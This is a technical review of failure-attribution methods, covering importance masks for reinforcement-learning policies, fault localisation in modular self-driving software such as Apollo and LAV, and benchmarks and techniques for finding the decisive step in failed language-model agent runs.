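In the table-tennis game Pong, the mask freely replaces actions while the ball flies towards the opponent but leaves them alone as the ball nears the agent's paddle. In Connect 4, it picks out the opening move and the last two moves of a win.

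Across ten games, the masked agents' reward differed from the original by 5.17% on average and 14.98% at most. This figure means little by itself, because a mask that replaced almost no actions would change the reward even less, and in five of the games the training gave no bonus for replacing actions. A more informative test replays a run up to its most important stretch, forces random actions during that stretch, and then returns control to the policy. In every game, randomizing the stretches StateMask chose changed the reward more, relative to their length, than randomizing those chosen by three earlier methods. This test somewhat favours StateMask, because the mask was trained with the same random replacement. When Cheng and colleagues attacked the Pong agent at 10% of the steps, its win rate fell by 85 percentage points if StateMask chose the steps and by 36 if the lazy gap did. In Connect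 4, the win rate fell by 35 points with StateMask and 33 with the best earlier method.

Random replacement also takes the agent into states it would not normally reach. A car that steers at random for a second may end up sideways across two lanes, a situation its policy has no experience with. The step where the random steering began then looks important because the policy can't recover from a situation that would never have arisen otherwise. *Ranking Policy Decisions* (2020) describes an earlier method that also swaps actions and ranks states by the effect, but lets the engineer choose the replacement, which can be a default action or a complete, simpler policy. For a car, holding the lane would be a more realistic default than random steering.

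*MAGIC-MASK* (2025) extends StateMask to teams of agents that share what their masks have learned. *RICE* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) simplifies the mask's training and also retrains policies from the important states. It assumes that a random action is never better on average than the policy's own, so the mask can simply maximise reward, with a bonus for each action it replaces. The paper reports similar accuracy and faster training. But the assumption fails where a policy reliably makes a bad mistake. If a car always turns into a wall at one junction, a random action there raises the reward, so the simplified mask replaces the action and marks the junction as unimportant. StateMask's original objective penalises any change in reward, up or down, so a mask trained with it should leave that action alone. However, a replacement that raises the reward at one step can offset one that lowers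 it at another, and the mask may then mark both steps as unimportant.

### Importance is not blame

In Pong, the steps before the ball reaches the paddle are important whether the agent hits the ball or misses it. To assign blame, an engineer has to measure how much worse the agent's action was than the best one available, using maxₐ Q(s, a) − Q(s, aₜ). If the best action succeeds 95% of the time and the worst 5%, the choice is very important, but an agent that took the best action has done nothing wrong. *Who is Responsible?* (2024) applies this logic to groups of agents by comparing what they did with what would have happened under policies that minimise the probability of an unsafe state.

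The difficulty is that someone has to know the best action. As *Learning a Shield* points out, deciding in general whether an action was suboptimal is equivalent to learning an optimal policy. An engineer who has a merely competent controller can still get a useful answer. She restores the failed run at successive steps, lets the controller take over before the policy acts, and records how often it succeeds. Suppose she gets these results:

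| Controller takes over at | Probability of success | Drop by the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| Step 2 | 0.93 | 0.53 |
| Step 3 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Step 4 | 0.05 | – |

The probability of success drops most between steps 2 and 3, so the error is the policy's action at step 2, when success was still likely. The first step at which success is unlikely comes later, at step 3 with a threshold of 0.5 or step 4 with a threshold of 0.1. The step at which the probability falls below such a threshold and stays there is the *point of no return*. A safety monitor has to act before it, but a designer who examined only the policy's action at step 4 would miss the error, because that action could hardly affect the outcome. If the probability instead declined evenly over ten steps, no single action would be the error, though the probability would still cross the threshold at some step.

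About ten takeovers per step are enough to reveal a drop from 0.93 to 0.40, but distinguishing 0.95 from 0.93 takes more than a thousand per step.

The drop can also be bad luck. If a gust of wind hit the car during step 2, its probability of success might have fallen to 0.40 whatever the policy did. The engineer can replay step 2 with the same gust and let the controller choose the action. If the probability of success stays near 0.93, the policy's action was at fault. *Look Back* (Kim, Abbasov and colleagues, 2026) uses the same idea in training, comparing actions under identical randomness to separate their effects from luck.

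### Measuring the point of no return

In *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026) estimated points of no return for a simulated robot arm that follows written instructions, such as putting two moka pots on a stove. They restored saved states from 51 failed runs and ran the same policy about four times from each state, with some randomness in its actions so that it would not just repeat the failure. The point of no return was the earliest tested state from which the success rate stayed at or below 0.1.

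They also trained a predictor to estimate the risk of failure from the policy's internal activity. When this estimate jumped suddenly, the success rate had already fallen to 0.1 or below in 83% of cases, so a sudden jump is poor evidence of when the error happened.

The estimates are rough, since one success in four tries is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.05 to 0.70. With fewer than 100 steps left, almost every continuation failed because time ran out. In one run the arm was stuck against the roof of a microwave from about step 207, but the added randomness sometimes shook it free, which delayed the measured point of no return. The same policy also ran the continuations, so the figures show only whether that policy could have recovered, and a better one might have recovered where it could not.

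Results from a separate controller depend on how good that controller is. *SafeExplorer* (2026) replayed recovery controllers from the states in which simulated robots had triggered them. The reliable controllers saved about 97% to 100% of these runs. An unreliable one, on a four-legged robot, saved 91.3% or 70.4%, depending on how the main policy had learned to use it. A low success rate can therefore reflect a weak recovery controller or a hard situation. To account for hard situations, *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers* (2026) marks a state as risky only if a reference policy does better from it than the controller under test.

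*Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems* (Schmalz and Jain, 2026) uses a definition of *fault* that doesn't depend on any particular controller. A state is safe if some safe policy exists from it, and a fault is an action that leads from a safe state to an unsafe one. The most effective earlier algorithm for deciding whether a state is safe could take exponential time in the number of states, while the paper's algorithm always runs in polynomial time. But it needs a model of the possible states and outcomes, which is rarely practical for a car in traffic. Someone testing driving software will usually have to pick a particular controller and accept that a more skilful one might have saved the run at a later step.

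## Which part of the software was at fault?

When a single network turns sensor readings directly into steering, an engineer can look for the moment of a mistake but can't test parts of the network separately. Many self-driving systems, including Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, and LAV, a smaller research system, are instead divided into *modules*, programs that each do one job and pass messages to one another. After a crash, an engineer can ask which module went wrong. Different teams usually write different modules, so finding the faulty one also shows which team is responsible for the bug.

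### How an error travels

Sensing collects camera images and laser measurements. Perception turns them into a list of objects, each with a position, a size and a speed. Prediction estimates where those objects will go next, planning chooses a path and a speed, and control converts the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands. A localisation module tracks the car's own position. In Apollo, these modules typically run at least ten times a second, and a single planning message can hold more than a thousand numbers.

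A planner can work correctly and still make the car behave badly if it receives a wrong prediction. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a bug of this kind from Apollo's history in *Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems*. A car stays behind a nearly stationary vehicle, although it has room to overtake, because the prediction module expects the other vehicle to get in the way. The error comes from a filter that should have ruled out lane changes by nearby vehicles but also removed the predictions in which they stayed in their lane. From the car's behavior alone, the planner looks overcautious.

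Fault is harder to assign in the crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing* (Wan, Huai et al., 2024) examines the crash using the official investigation. The car detected the woman, who was pushing a bicycle across the road, 5.2 seconds before impact. The software classified her first as a stationary vehicle and later as an unknown stationary object, and each change of label erased the record of her earlier movement. As a result, the predicted path was wrong, and the car planned a route around an object it expected to stay still. Someone who saw only the predictions would blame the prediction module, though its error came from perception. The messages also don't show whether the planner could have handled a pedestrian crossing there if it had received a correct prediction.

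Errors can also disappear before they affect how the vehicle drives. If perception misses a distant car for a few frames, object tracking may fill the gap. But an early error that does change the vehicle's movement also changes what its sensors record next, and can make almost every later message differ from what it would have been. An engineer who just looks for abnormal messages will find many, most of them harmless or caused by an earlier error.

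Standard debugging tools don't help much in finding the faulty part. A common technique compares the lines of code that run in failing tests with those that run in passing ones, but as Shaw and colleagues point out, most modules of a driving system run in every test. They searched for research on debugging self-driving software published from 2015 to February 2025 and ended up with only 15 papers.

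### Replacing a module's output with the truth

A simulator holds the true position of every object, and the tester has usually fixed where each one will go. Wan and colleagues use this information to find out what would have happened if a module had made no mistakes. They replace the output of perception, prediction or localisation with the true values and run the scene again. For control, they move the simulated car exactly along its planned path.

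Nobody has a perfect planner to substitute for the car's own, so the method tests the planner by elimination. If the car still fails when every other module is perfect, the planner is at fault. Otherwise, the method replaces the other modules with perfect versions one at a time until the failure goes away. A binary search then finds the last moment at which correct output from the faulty module would still have prevented the failure.

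The tool identified the right module for all eight real Apollo bugs in the test, taking 2 to 17 minutes for each. But seven of the eight were in the planner, so a tool that always chose the planner would have done nearly as well. A second test is better evidence because Wan and colleagues planted faults in all five modules, and the tool again identified the right module every time.

The method assumes that only one module is at fault. If perception and control each made an error big enough to cause the crash by itself, the search would clear both, just as the but-for test cleared the late sensor and the wet road. The result also depends on the order of the tests. In the Uber crash, correct predictions alone might have saved the pedestrian, but the tool tests perception first and would stop there if correcting perception prevented the crash.

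### ROCAS: from the scene to a setting

Feng, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *ROCAS*, look for both the thing in the scene that triggered the accident and the software setting that let it happen. Their method has been the usual reference point for later work on self-driving software. It has four steps:

1. Replay the accident in a simulator from the recorded positions of the car and everything around it.
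2. Search for the smallest change to the scene that averts the accident. The search can alter a vehicle's colour, position or speed, switch a traffic light, remove a building or change the weather. It favours objects close to the car and in front of it.
3. Compare the messages from the accident with those from the altered, accident-free run, and find the module that deviated first.
4. Search that module's settings for the smallest change that averts the accident in the original scene.

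For step 3, Feng and colleagues treat each message as a tree of nested fields and give every pair of messages a difference score from 0 to 1. Two single values score 0 if they are equal and 1 if they are not. Two lists score 1 if their lengths differ. Otherwise, a field's score is the average of the scores of its parts. Suppose two planning messages each contain a lane number and a list of ten points. If the lane numbers are the same but two of the points differ completely, the lists score 0.2 and the messages score (0 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.1.

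A difference of a millimetre counts as much as one of ten metres, so even two runs of the same scene rarely score zero. The method therefore looks for sudden jumps above the usual noise. It starts from the control module and traces the jumps backwards through the modules, keeping a link only if the earlier jump came at most three seconds before the later one. The module with the earliest remaining jump is the suspected source of the fault.

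Step 3 makes step 4 practical by reducing the number of settings to search. Apollo has 1,114 settings, of which 222 belong to planning and 55 to control. Even after this narrowing, the search through settings took 76% of the total time. Without the narrowing, the search found nothing in 12 hours.

The last step also requires the car to drive much as it originally did until just before the accident. Without that condition, the search could avoid any crash by keeping the car parked.

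### The red truck in the roundabout

In Feng and colleagues' main example, LAV stops a car in the middle of a roundabout, where another vehicle could rear-end it. One of LAV's networks uses a telephoto camera image to estimate the probability that the car should brake for a red light or a hazard, and the car brakes hard whenever this probability exceeds 0.1. The probability is normally close to zero when there is no red light, but a red truck ahead, seen from a particular angle, looked enough like a red light to raise it to about 0.2.

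The car drives through if the truck is removed, or if the truck stays and the braking threshold is set to 0.5. Raising the speed limit in the settings makes no difference. ROCAS therefore reports the truck as the trigger and the braking threshold as the misconfiguration.

The threshold is a cause by the but-for test, and arguably the root cause. No detector is perfect, a score of 0.2 is low, and coming to a full stop in traffic on a 10% estimate is an odd rule. But the network's score for the truck is also a but-for cause, and that score was the actual error.

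The threshold also determines how high the network's score must be before the car stops at a real red light. Suppose a real light scores 0.9 in good conditions but only 0.3 against a low sun. With a threshold of 0.1, the car stops in both cases, but with 0.5 it drives through the light when the sun is low. Before changing the setting, an engineer needs to know whether real lights ever score that low. She can't learn this from the roundabout run, because it contains no red light.

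To check for side effects, Feng and colleagues tested the new settings on 200 slightly altered versions of the original runs. The car completed more of these runs with each new setting than with the old one. This is reassuring about similar situations, but small variations on a needless stop are a poor test of whether the car still stops when it needs to.

Their other results show the same problem to different degrees:

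| Accident | Scene change that averted it | Setting | Old value | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car takes a slow vehicle for a stationary one | Vehicle moves at 1.2 m/s instead of 0.98 | Speed below which an object counts as still | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| Car won't pass between two stopped vehicles | One vehicle stands 5 cm to the side | Sideways clearance | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Car stops for a red truck | Truck removed | Braking threshold | 0.10 | 0.20 |
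| Car stops for the wrong traffic light | Light turns green | Braking threshold | 0.10 | 0.90 |

The slow vehicle is the most convincing case. The software counted anything below 0.99 m/s as stationary, and the vehicle was moving at 0.98 m/s, so the setting directly explains the error. But the repaired car would still treat a vehicle moving at 0.4 m/s as stationary.

For the stopped vehicles, Wan and colleagues used their own method to trace what appears to be the same bug to the same setting, which is good evidence that the setting matters. But they attribute the fault to the clearance being a fixed number when it should adapt to the situation, and ROCAS can only propose another fixed number.

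The car responded to a traffic light that was red but did not apply to it. Here the threshold is clearly a lever, a setting that can change the outcome without correcting the fault. Raising it to 0.9 would make the car ignore that light, but also any light ahead that scores below 0.9. No threshold can separate the lights that apply to the car from those that don't, because the score carries no information about which road a light controls.

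The new value for the red truck is also suspicious, because the score hovered around 0.2 and a threshold of 0.20 leaves almost no margin. A search for the smallest change that works tends to produce settings with this problem.

Feng and colleagues studied 144 accidents of 12 types, collected from earlier research on finding failures. They identified a trigger for all 12 types and a setting for ten. The two exceptions, with seven accidents between them, were other vehicles hitting the car from the side or behind, and the car wandering into kerbs or plants when it had no possible route. They concluded that the software lacked a feature in both cases, so there was no setting to correct. Three types account for 116 of the accidents, and the published results list one setting per type, so the evidence is less broad than one might assume from the total. Feng and colleagues say the method can help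 engineers tune a setting, but a person still has to work out why it matters and how to fix it.

### Working from the recording alone

The methods above all depend on being able to run the accident again. *ACAV* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) instead cuts a recording down to the relevant seconds and checks the messages in them against safety rules from California's traffic law and driver's handbook. It found causes in 103 of 110 simulated Apollo accidents, but it reported 264 causal events in total, more than two per accident, so an engineer often still has to decide which one to pursue.

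Shaw and colleagues noted in a January 2026 study that no automated tool could yet pinpoint the lines of code behind a driving failure. In July, Zheng and colleagues published a partial solution called HINT, which uses language models to identify suspect functions rather than specific lines.

In the first phase, a program finds the interval in which the car broke a rule and redraws the scene from above. A language model lists the modules that might be responsible and picks a check for each. Each check tests whether a module's output makes sense given its input, the map and what happened next. The model then classifies each abnormal output as the source of the failure, an effect of an earlier error, a reaction to one, or unrelated. In the failed overtake, this step has to trace the failure back from the planner to the prediction.

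The second phase searches the module's code, task by task. One language-model agent reads only the design documents and writes down what a task should do. Another reads only the code and writes down what it does. Keeping them apart prevents the first agent from treating the existing code as correct. The system scores each task by the mismatch between the two descriptions, V, and discounts the score if the evidence is thin:

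S = p₀ + (V − p₀) × R_g × R_c

Here p₀ is 1 divided by the number of candidate tasks, R_g measures how well the documents support the first description, and R_c measures how much of the relevant code the second agent read. With ten tasks, a mismatch of 0.9, good documents (0.8) and complete code (1), the score is 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.74. If the documents are poor (0.2), the score drops to 0.26, below the cut-off of 0.3, and the system discards the task. The system could therefore miss a real bug in a badly documented part of the code.

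Zheng and colleagues tested HINT on 63 planted faults and nine real bugs from Apollo's history. The table compares HINT with Claude Code, a general coding agent, which received the failure record, the design documents and the code. A class is a unit of code that groups related functions.

| | Claude Code | HINT |
|---|---|---|
| Planted faults: right class in top five | 28.6% | 66.7% |
| Planted faults: right function in top ten | 25.4% | 81.0% |
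| Real bugs: right class in top five | 5 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| Real bugs: right function in top ten | 5 of 9 | 7 of 9 |

HINT named the right module for eight of the nine real bugs. Without the scene description it got only three right, so the model needed a description of the traffic as well as the numbers. HINT beat Claude Code by only two bugs, and both systems ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, so a current coding agent might well do better. None of the faults was in perception, so the test included nothing like the red truck.

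### Twelve incidents with mining trucks

Volvo Autonomous Solutions runs driverless trucks in mines and quarries. When one misbehaves, the engineers typically get a short ticket with an approximate time, sometimes a guess at the cause, and a recording of several gigabytes. In *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses*, Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues (2026) built a system of language-model agents to investigate such incidents.

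In early trials, a single agent tended to seize on the reporter's guess. The new workflow therefore begins by splitting the ticket into what the reporter saw and what the reporter thinks caused it. Mostly conventional software then extracts a timeline from the recording. Four analysts, each a separate session of the language model, study the timeline and the neutral description using different methods. One builds fault trees, which break a failure down into possible combinations of causes, and another follows function calls through the code. A fifth analyst, the only one to see the reporter's theory, must look for evidence for and against it. The workflow then merges the hypotheses and ranks them, giving extra weight to any that several analysts reached independently.

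They tested it on 12 past incidents, using the code as it was before each fix, against a single agent with the same model and tools:

| | Team of analysts | Single agent |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty file in top three hypotheses | 10 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| Faulty function in top three hypotheses | 6 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| Median cost per incident | $8.69 | $0.94 |

Seegers and colleagues acknowledge that the gap of two incidents may be due to chance. One team investigation also costs about as much as nine runs of the single agent, and they did not test whether nine runs would close the gap. Still, both methods cost very little compared with a day of an engineer's time.

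One incident shows the purpose of the separation. A truck under a reduced speed limit stopped at the edge of a drop, and in some repeat runs drove onto it. The software searched for undrivable ground only below a certain speed, and the truck had briefly exceeded its limit, which switched the search off. The reporter had noticed the excess speed and blamed the speed control. The single agent adopted that theory in all three of its hypotheses and missed the bug. An analyst that knew about the excess speed but not about the theory found the bug, but no other analyst did, so the workflow ranked the right answer third.

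Discarding reporters' theories would also have been a mistake, because in another incident only the analyst that had seen the reporter's theory found the correct explanation.

Two Volvo engineers who knew the actual fixes rated the team's top three hypotheses for each incident. One accepted at least one hypothesis as naming the defect in nine of the 12 incidents, the other in only four. The stricter engineer accepted nothing that the other had rejected, so they seem to have differed mainly in how complete an explanation had to be. Either engineer's ratings alone would have been an unreliable check on the explanations. In three incidents, the team pointed to a file or module that the fix had changed, but neither engineer accepted its explanation of the failure. The timelines were rated more favorably, and each engineer judged that they at least narrowed the search to the right area in nine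 incidents.

### Re-running the accident or reading the record

Wan's and Feng's methods change something and rerun the accident. According to Zheng and colleagues, the more recent *ADSDx* (2025) does too. If the car no longer stops in the roundabout, the change made the difference, at least in the simulator. A recording can't establish what made the difference. In the failed overtake, it shows a wrong prediction followed by a car that stayed where it was, but the planner might have kept the car there even with a correct prediction. Some causes also leave nothing unusual in a recording. Seegers and colleagues mention a message that never arrived and a value that was wrong but within its normal range.

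Re-running has its own weaknesses. Someone has to rebuild the scene, which is a lot of work for a loaded truck on a wet mine road. Feng and colleagues used only simulated accidents, partly because companies keep real ones private. Chance can also affect the result, since they ran LAV in CARLA, a simulator where Osikowicz and colleagues found flaky scenarios. Wan and colleagues' tool picked the wrong message for only one planted fault, and they suspect this kind of randomness was the reason.

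For a failure found in simulation, re-running is the better choice, since the scene already exists and an intervention is stronger evidence than a plausible explanation. For an incident in a mine, the recording may be the only evidence available. The two approaches would also work well together. Seegers and colleagues suggest testing each hypothesis in its own simulated scenario, which would take far fewer runs than searching through a module's 200 settings.

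## Which step of a language-model agent's run caused the failure?

A language-model agent also leaves a recording, which an engineer can read directly because most of it is text. In *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) divide each step into the agent's reasoning, the action it proposes, the action it takes and the environment's response. The action is often a *tool call*, a request that an ordinary program carries out, such as a web search or a shell command. In a system with several agents, an orchestrator might send written instructions to separate agents for browsing, file handling and programming, and read their replies. Unlike Apollo's modules, which pass messages along a fixed route, a team of agents can choose the route during a run, so two runs of the same task may look quite different.

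Reading such a recording takes time because a long run can exceed 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words), most of them irrelevant to the failure, and there may be no error message to search for. An ordinary program usually stops with an error near the line that went wrong, but an agent that misreads a number keeps using it. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a travel-planning run in which every tool worked but an agent recorded nightly lodging prices as totals for two nights. A later check corrected the food and activity budget but not the lodging total, so the plan was still wrong.

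### What makes a step decisive

*Failure attribution* means naming the agent and the step responsible for a failed run. Let Z = 1 if a run succeeds and Z = 0 if it fails. For a failed run, keep everything before step t, replace the action at step t with a correct one, let the agents continue from there, and call the new run τₜ. The decisive step is

t* = min { t : the action at step t was an error, and Z(τₜ) = 1 }

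and the responsible agent is the one that acted at t*.

Under this but-for test, the decisive step is the earliest one where the original action was an error and replacing it would have made the run succeed. Without the requirement that the action be an error, step 1 would be decisive in every failed run, because replacing it with the finished answer would make the run succeed.

The definition has the usual problem with overdetermination. If two agents make unrelated mistakes and either one alone would spoil the answer, no single correction rescues the run, so it has no decisive step. *FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) therefore looks for the smallest set of steps whose correction would recover the right answer, although in practice it mostly predicts a single step, as the benchmark requires. Researchers dispute how reliable the benchmarks' labels are, but the scores below are calculated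 as if the labels were correct.

### Who&When

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, proposed automating failure attribution and published a benchmark for it, Who&When. It contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems, on questions that typically require web searches, files or calculations. An algorithm assembled the teams of agents for 126 of the runs, labelled "algorithm-generated". People designed the one team behind the other 58, which are labelled "hand-crafted" and are usually much longer. The errors in both subsets arose naturally. Three annotators labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step, discussed the cases they were unsure about, and checked one another's work.

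They tested three ways of prompting a language model to act as the judge:

- **Whole log.** The judge reads the entire run and names an agent and a step.
- **Step by step.** The judge reads one more step at a time and stops when it decides that the latest step contains the mistake.
- **Binary search.** The judge says which half of the run contains the mistake, then which half of that half, until one step remains. A run of 128 steps takes seven such decisions.

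The best-known results are 53.5% accuracy in identifying the responsible agent, using the whole-log prompt, and 14.2% in identifying the step, using the step-by-step prompt. Each figure is an average over the two subsets and over tests with and without the correct answer to the question given to the judge. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) later found in *ReCast* that picking a step at random is right 16.4% of the time on the algorithm-generated runs and 5.8% on the hand-crafted ones. That averages about 11%, so the original judges were only slightly better than chance at identifying the step.

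Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*, repeated the three prompts with newer models on all 184 runs. Binary search now did best, naming the exact step in 31.5% to 37.5% of runs depending on the model, and the whole-log prompt did worst, at 14.7% to 17.9%. But with GLM-5.2, the whole-log prompt named the exact step in 17.9% of runs and came within one step in 46.7%. An engineer who opens the log one step away from the mistake will probably find it, so exact accuracy understates how useful this prompt is.

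### Tracing an error back to its source

A judge that considers each step separately tends to choose one that looks bad, and the steps after a mistake often look worse than the mistake itself. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues call this *downstream contamination* in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026). In their example, a wrong click at step 12 opens an irrelevant page, and the agent's attempts to recover in the following steps also go wrong.

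FALAT, published in June 2026, deals with this by working out which steps depend on which. It first writes down how the task should be done, using the task, the agents' roles and tools, and the wrong final answer. It leaves out the steps in between because a run that goes wrong early can remain consistent with itself, and a judge that has read it may adopt the agents' mistaken assumptions. FALAT then lists the steps that depart from its expectation and labels the links between them. If step 9 only builds on a wrong value from step 4, step 4 becomes the candidate instead. If step 6 corrects that value before anything uses it, FALAT drops step 4 as a candidate. It keeps the three strongest candidates and judges whether correcting each one would recover the right answer. This resembles the test in the definition, but the model predicts the outcome from the log without re-running the agents.

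Rafi and colleagues report a step accuracy of 46.0% on the algorithm-generated runs and 29.1% on the hand-crafted ones, each with the best of the three judge models they tried.

DeFA, from October 2026, first maps the links between steps across the whole run. Some links follow from the way the agents communicate, such as a tool request and its result. Others connect a piece of information to a later step that uses it. If the run is long, the model reads one segment in full alongside summaries of the others. The model then picks out suspicious steps, traces where their information came from and what later steps did with it, and compares the candidates.

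In one Who&When run, the agents had to find how many films two top-ten rankings had in common. At step 12, a browsing agent retrieved a table of film rankings. At step 16, an assistant agent compared the two lists. At step 19, the system reported five shared films, but the correct answer was six.

The wrong answer first appears as a result at step 19, but that step only passes on the count from step 16, so DeFA traces the error further back. The table from step 12 correctly lists *Demon Slayer* tenth, just above *Wonder Woman 1984*. At step 16, the assistant left out *Demon Slayer* and put *Wonder Woman 1984* in the top ten. DeFA therefore identifies step 16 as the cause, which matches the human label. If the table had lacked *Demon Slayer*, the same chain of steps (12 → 16 → 19) would have led back to step 12.

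With GLM-5.2 as the judge, DeFA identified the right step in 52.7% of all Who&When runs and the right agent in 72.3%. When Deng and colleagues removed the links and their explanations but gave the judge the same candidate steps and evidence, step accuracy fell to 40.2%. The final candidates included the labelled step in 83.2% of runs, so more errors came from choosing the wrong candidate than from leaving out the right one.

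DeFA's highest score is 80.3%, on 300 text runs from Who&When Pro, a newer benchmark in which researchers plant the errors. The plain whole-log prompt scored 69.7% on the same runs, so DeFA's score is higher than on the original benchmark mostly because these runs are easier. According to Zhang, Feng and colleagues, runs in Who&When Pro average only 7.5 steps.

### Checking the run against rules

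A tool's documentation, a company's policy and the earlier steps of a run all imply rules that the next step should satisfy. *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write these rules. Some apply to every run, such as the rule that a tool call must supply all required arguments, while others depend on what has happened so far. In one shopping run, an agent looked up a product and reported 11 available T-shirt options. AgentRx wrote a rule that compares the agent's figure with the number of options in the tool's reply, and the two did not match.

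Each rule includes a condition for when it applies. Ordinary code checks the simple rules, and a language model checks those that need interpretation. The judge then reads the run, a list of violations, and the evidence for each. It looks for the first failure from which the agents never recover, which is not always the step labelled in Who&When. In one run, the orchestrator worked around the labelled mistake by switching from the browsing agent to the file-handling agent. The run became unrecoverable only later, when the orchestrator made an error about a file path.

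Barke and colleagues tested AgentRx on 170 runs that they had labelled themselves, with GPT-5 as the judge:

| Type of run | Number of runs | Step accuracy, judge alone | Step accuracy, AgentRx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail customer service | 39 | 29.9% | 42.7% |
| Cloud-service incidents | 42 | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| Web and file tasks | 44 | 32.6% | 36.4% |
| Mixed, from earlier benchmarks | 45 | 51.9% | 61.5% |

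The rules clearly help in retail, where the agent has a written policy to follow, but the evidence is weaker elsewhere. The last column gives the best of several versions for each type of run, and for cloud incidents the best version used a checklist of failure types and no rule violations. The gain on web and file tasks is fewer than two runs.

A real violation can also mislead the judge. In one run, the orchestrator assumed that a PDF had downloaded when it had not. Much later, a safety filter blocked a step, and the judge attributed the failure to the filter rather than to the earlier assumption. The cheaper version of AgentRx, which generates all its rules at once, costs about $0.18 per run, compared with $0.05 for the judge alone. Both amounts are trivial compared with the cost of the 20 minutes or more that a person needed to label a typical run.

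### Training a model on planted faults

Labelling runs by hand is slow, which limits how many examples researchers have for training a model to identify the step that caused a failure. *AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) produced more than 2,000 labelled runs automatically.

One method applies the definition of a decisive step almost literally. A language model given the right answer proposes a small correction to the first step of a failed run, without revealing the answer, and the agents continue from there. If they still fail, the model tries the second step, then the third, until a correction leads to success, and the method labels that step decisive. Because the published procedure tries only one correction per step and stops at the first success, it can label a harmless step decisive if the agents happen to succeed by chance.

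The other way to label failures is to start from a successful run and plant an error in one step. If the altered run fails, the researchers already know where the error is. These labels are more certain, but planted errors may not resemble the ones that agents make on their own.

Qwen3-8B, a small open model, was trained on these runs by reinforcement learning, with a reward for naming the right agent and the right step. The trained tracer beat much larger models of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, on Who&When. It named the right step in 37.3% of the benchmark's algorithm-generated runs and 20.7% of its hand-crafted ones. Later methods have been more accurate.

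### Reading the judge's internal states

As a language model reads a run, each layer turns every token into a long list of numbers, called a *hidden state*. These numbers may contain information about the mistake that does not reach the model's written answer. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with *linear probes*. A probe multiplies each number in a hidden state by a learned weight and adds the results to score the step. The step with the highest score is the predicted cause of the failure.

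For a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, the best prompt found the failing step in 14.3% of algorithm-generated runs, and the probe found it in 47.6%. On hand-crafted runs, the figures were 7.1% and 28.6%. Zheng, Wu and colleagues call this difference a "knows-but-won't-say gap". They tried to close it with *grafting*, which identifies the parts of the network that focus on the failing step and strengthens that step's signal in the parts that produce the answer. Grafting raised the model's own accuracy to 30.2% on algorithm-generated runs and 10.7% on hand-crafted ones.

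The gap probably overstates how much information the model held about the failure. The probe was trained on labelled runs from the same benchmark, while the prompted model saw no examples. The probe could do fairly well just by learning which kinds of step tend to be labelled as the cause. Grafting is better evidence because the model itself produces the answer, but it also uses labelled runs to choose which parts of the network to connect.

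Jin and colleagues found that the unprocessed hidden states of decisive steps look much like those of other steps, so they trained a second network, ReCast, to tell the two apart, using 1,496 failed and 1,044 successful runs of their own. ReCast takes hidden states from selected layers of a frozen model, measures how far each step departs from the average step in a successful run, and ranks the steps in the context of the whole run. On Who&When, a benchmark it was not trained on, its step accuracy is 45.4% for algorithm-generated runs and 33.3% for hand-crafted ones.

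SOAP, a method from Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues, scores each step by how unusual its hidden state is. It then adds a share of the scores of later steps, giving most weight to the steps that drew most heavily on the earlier one. This can rank a wrong click above the failed attempts to recover from it. The method needs no labelled steps to build the scores, though Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues use some to tune its settings.

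These methods can analyse runs by proprietary agents because the model that reads the log need not be the one that produced it. But they rank the steps without explaining the ranking. For the film run, an engineer might get "step 16" and still have to find the missing film herself.

### Method or model?

The published step accuracies on Who&When look like this:

| Method | Algorithm-generated | Hand-crafted | All runs |
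|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 16.4% | 5.8% | – |
| AgenTracer | 37.3% | 20.7% | – |
| AgentRx, in DeFA's comparison | – | – | 39.7% |
| FALAT | 46.0% | 29.1% | – |
| ReCast | 45.4% | 33.3% | 41.6% |
| SOAP | 47.6% | 34.5% | – |
| DeFA | – | – | 52.7% |
| Step-by-step prompt, GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.4% | 35.7% | 47.3% |
| Step-by-step prompt, Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.0% | 39.3% | 44.0% |

The last two rows come from Zheng, Wu and colleagues, who tested several commercial models with one of the original 2025 prompts. The two models shown did about as well as the specialised methods, and only DeFA has a higher score over all runs. Much of the progress since 2025 may therefore come from better judge models, though the comparison is rough because the tests used different judges and different portions of the benchmark. The percentages for the commercial models correspond to 63 algorithm-generated and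 28 hand-crafted runs, so Opus 4.8 leads GPT-5.6 Terra on the hand-crafted subset by one run.

The method still affects accuracy when the judge stays the same. With each of three models, DeFA named the exact step at least 7.6 percentage points more often than any of the seven other methods tested. Its lead largely disappears when any answer within three steps of the right one counts as correct. By that measure, DeFA scores 71.7% with GLM-5.2 and the plain whole-log prompt scores 68.5%.

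### Long runs

Accuracy drops as runs get longer. With GLM-5.2, DeFA found the right step in 45.8% of Who&When runs with 11 to 32 steps, but in only 17.2% of those with 33 to 130.

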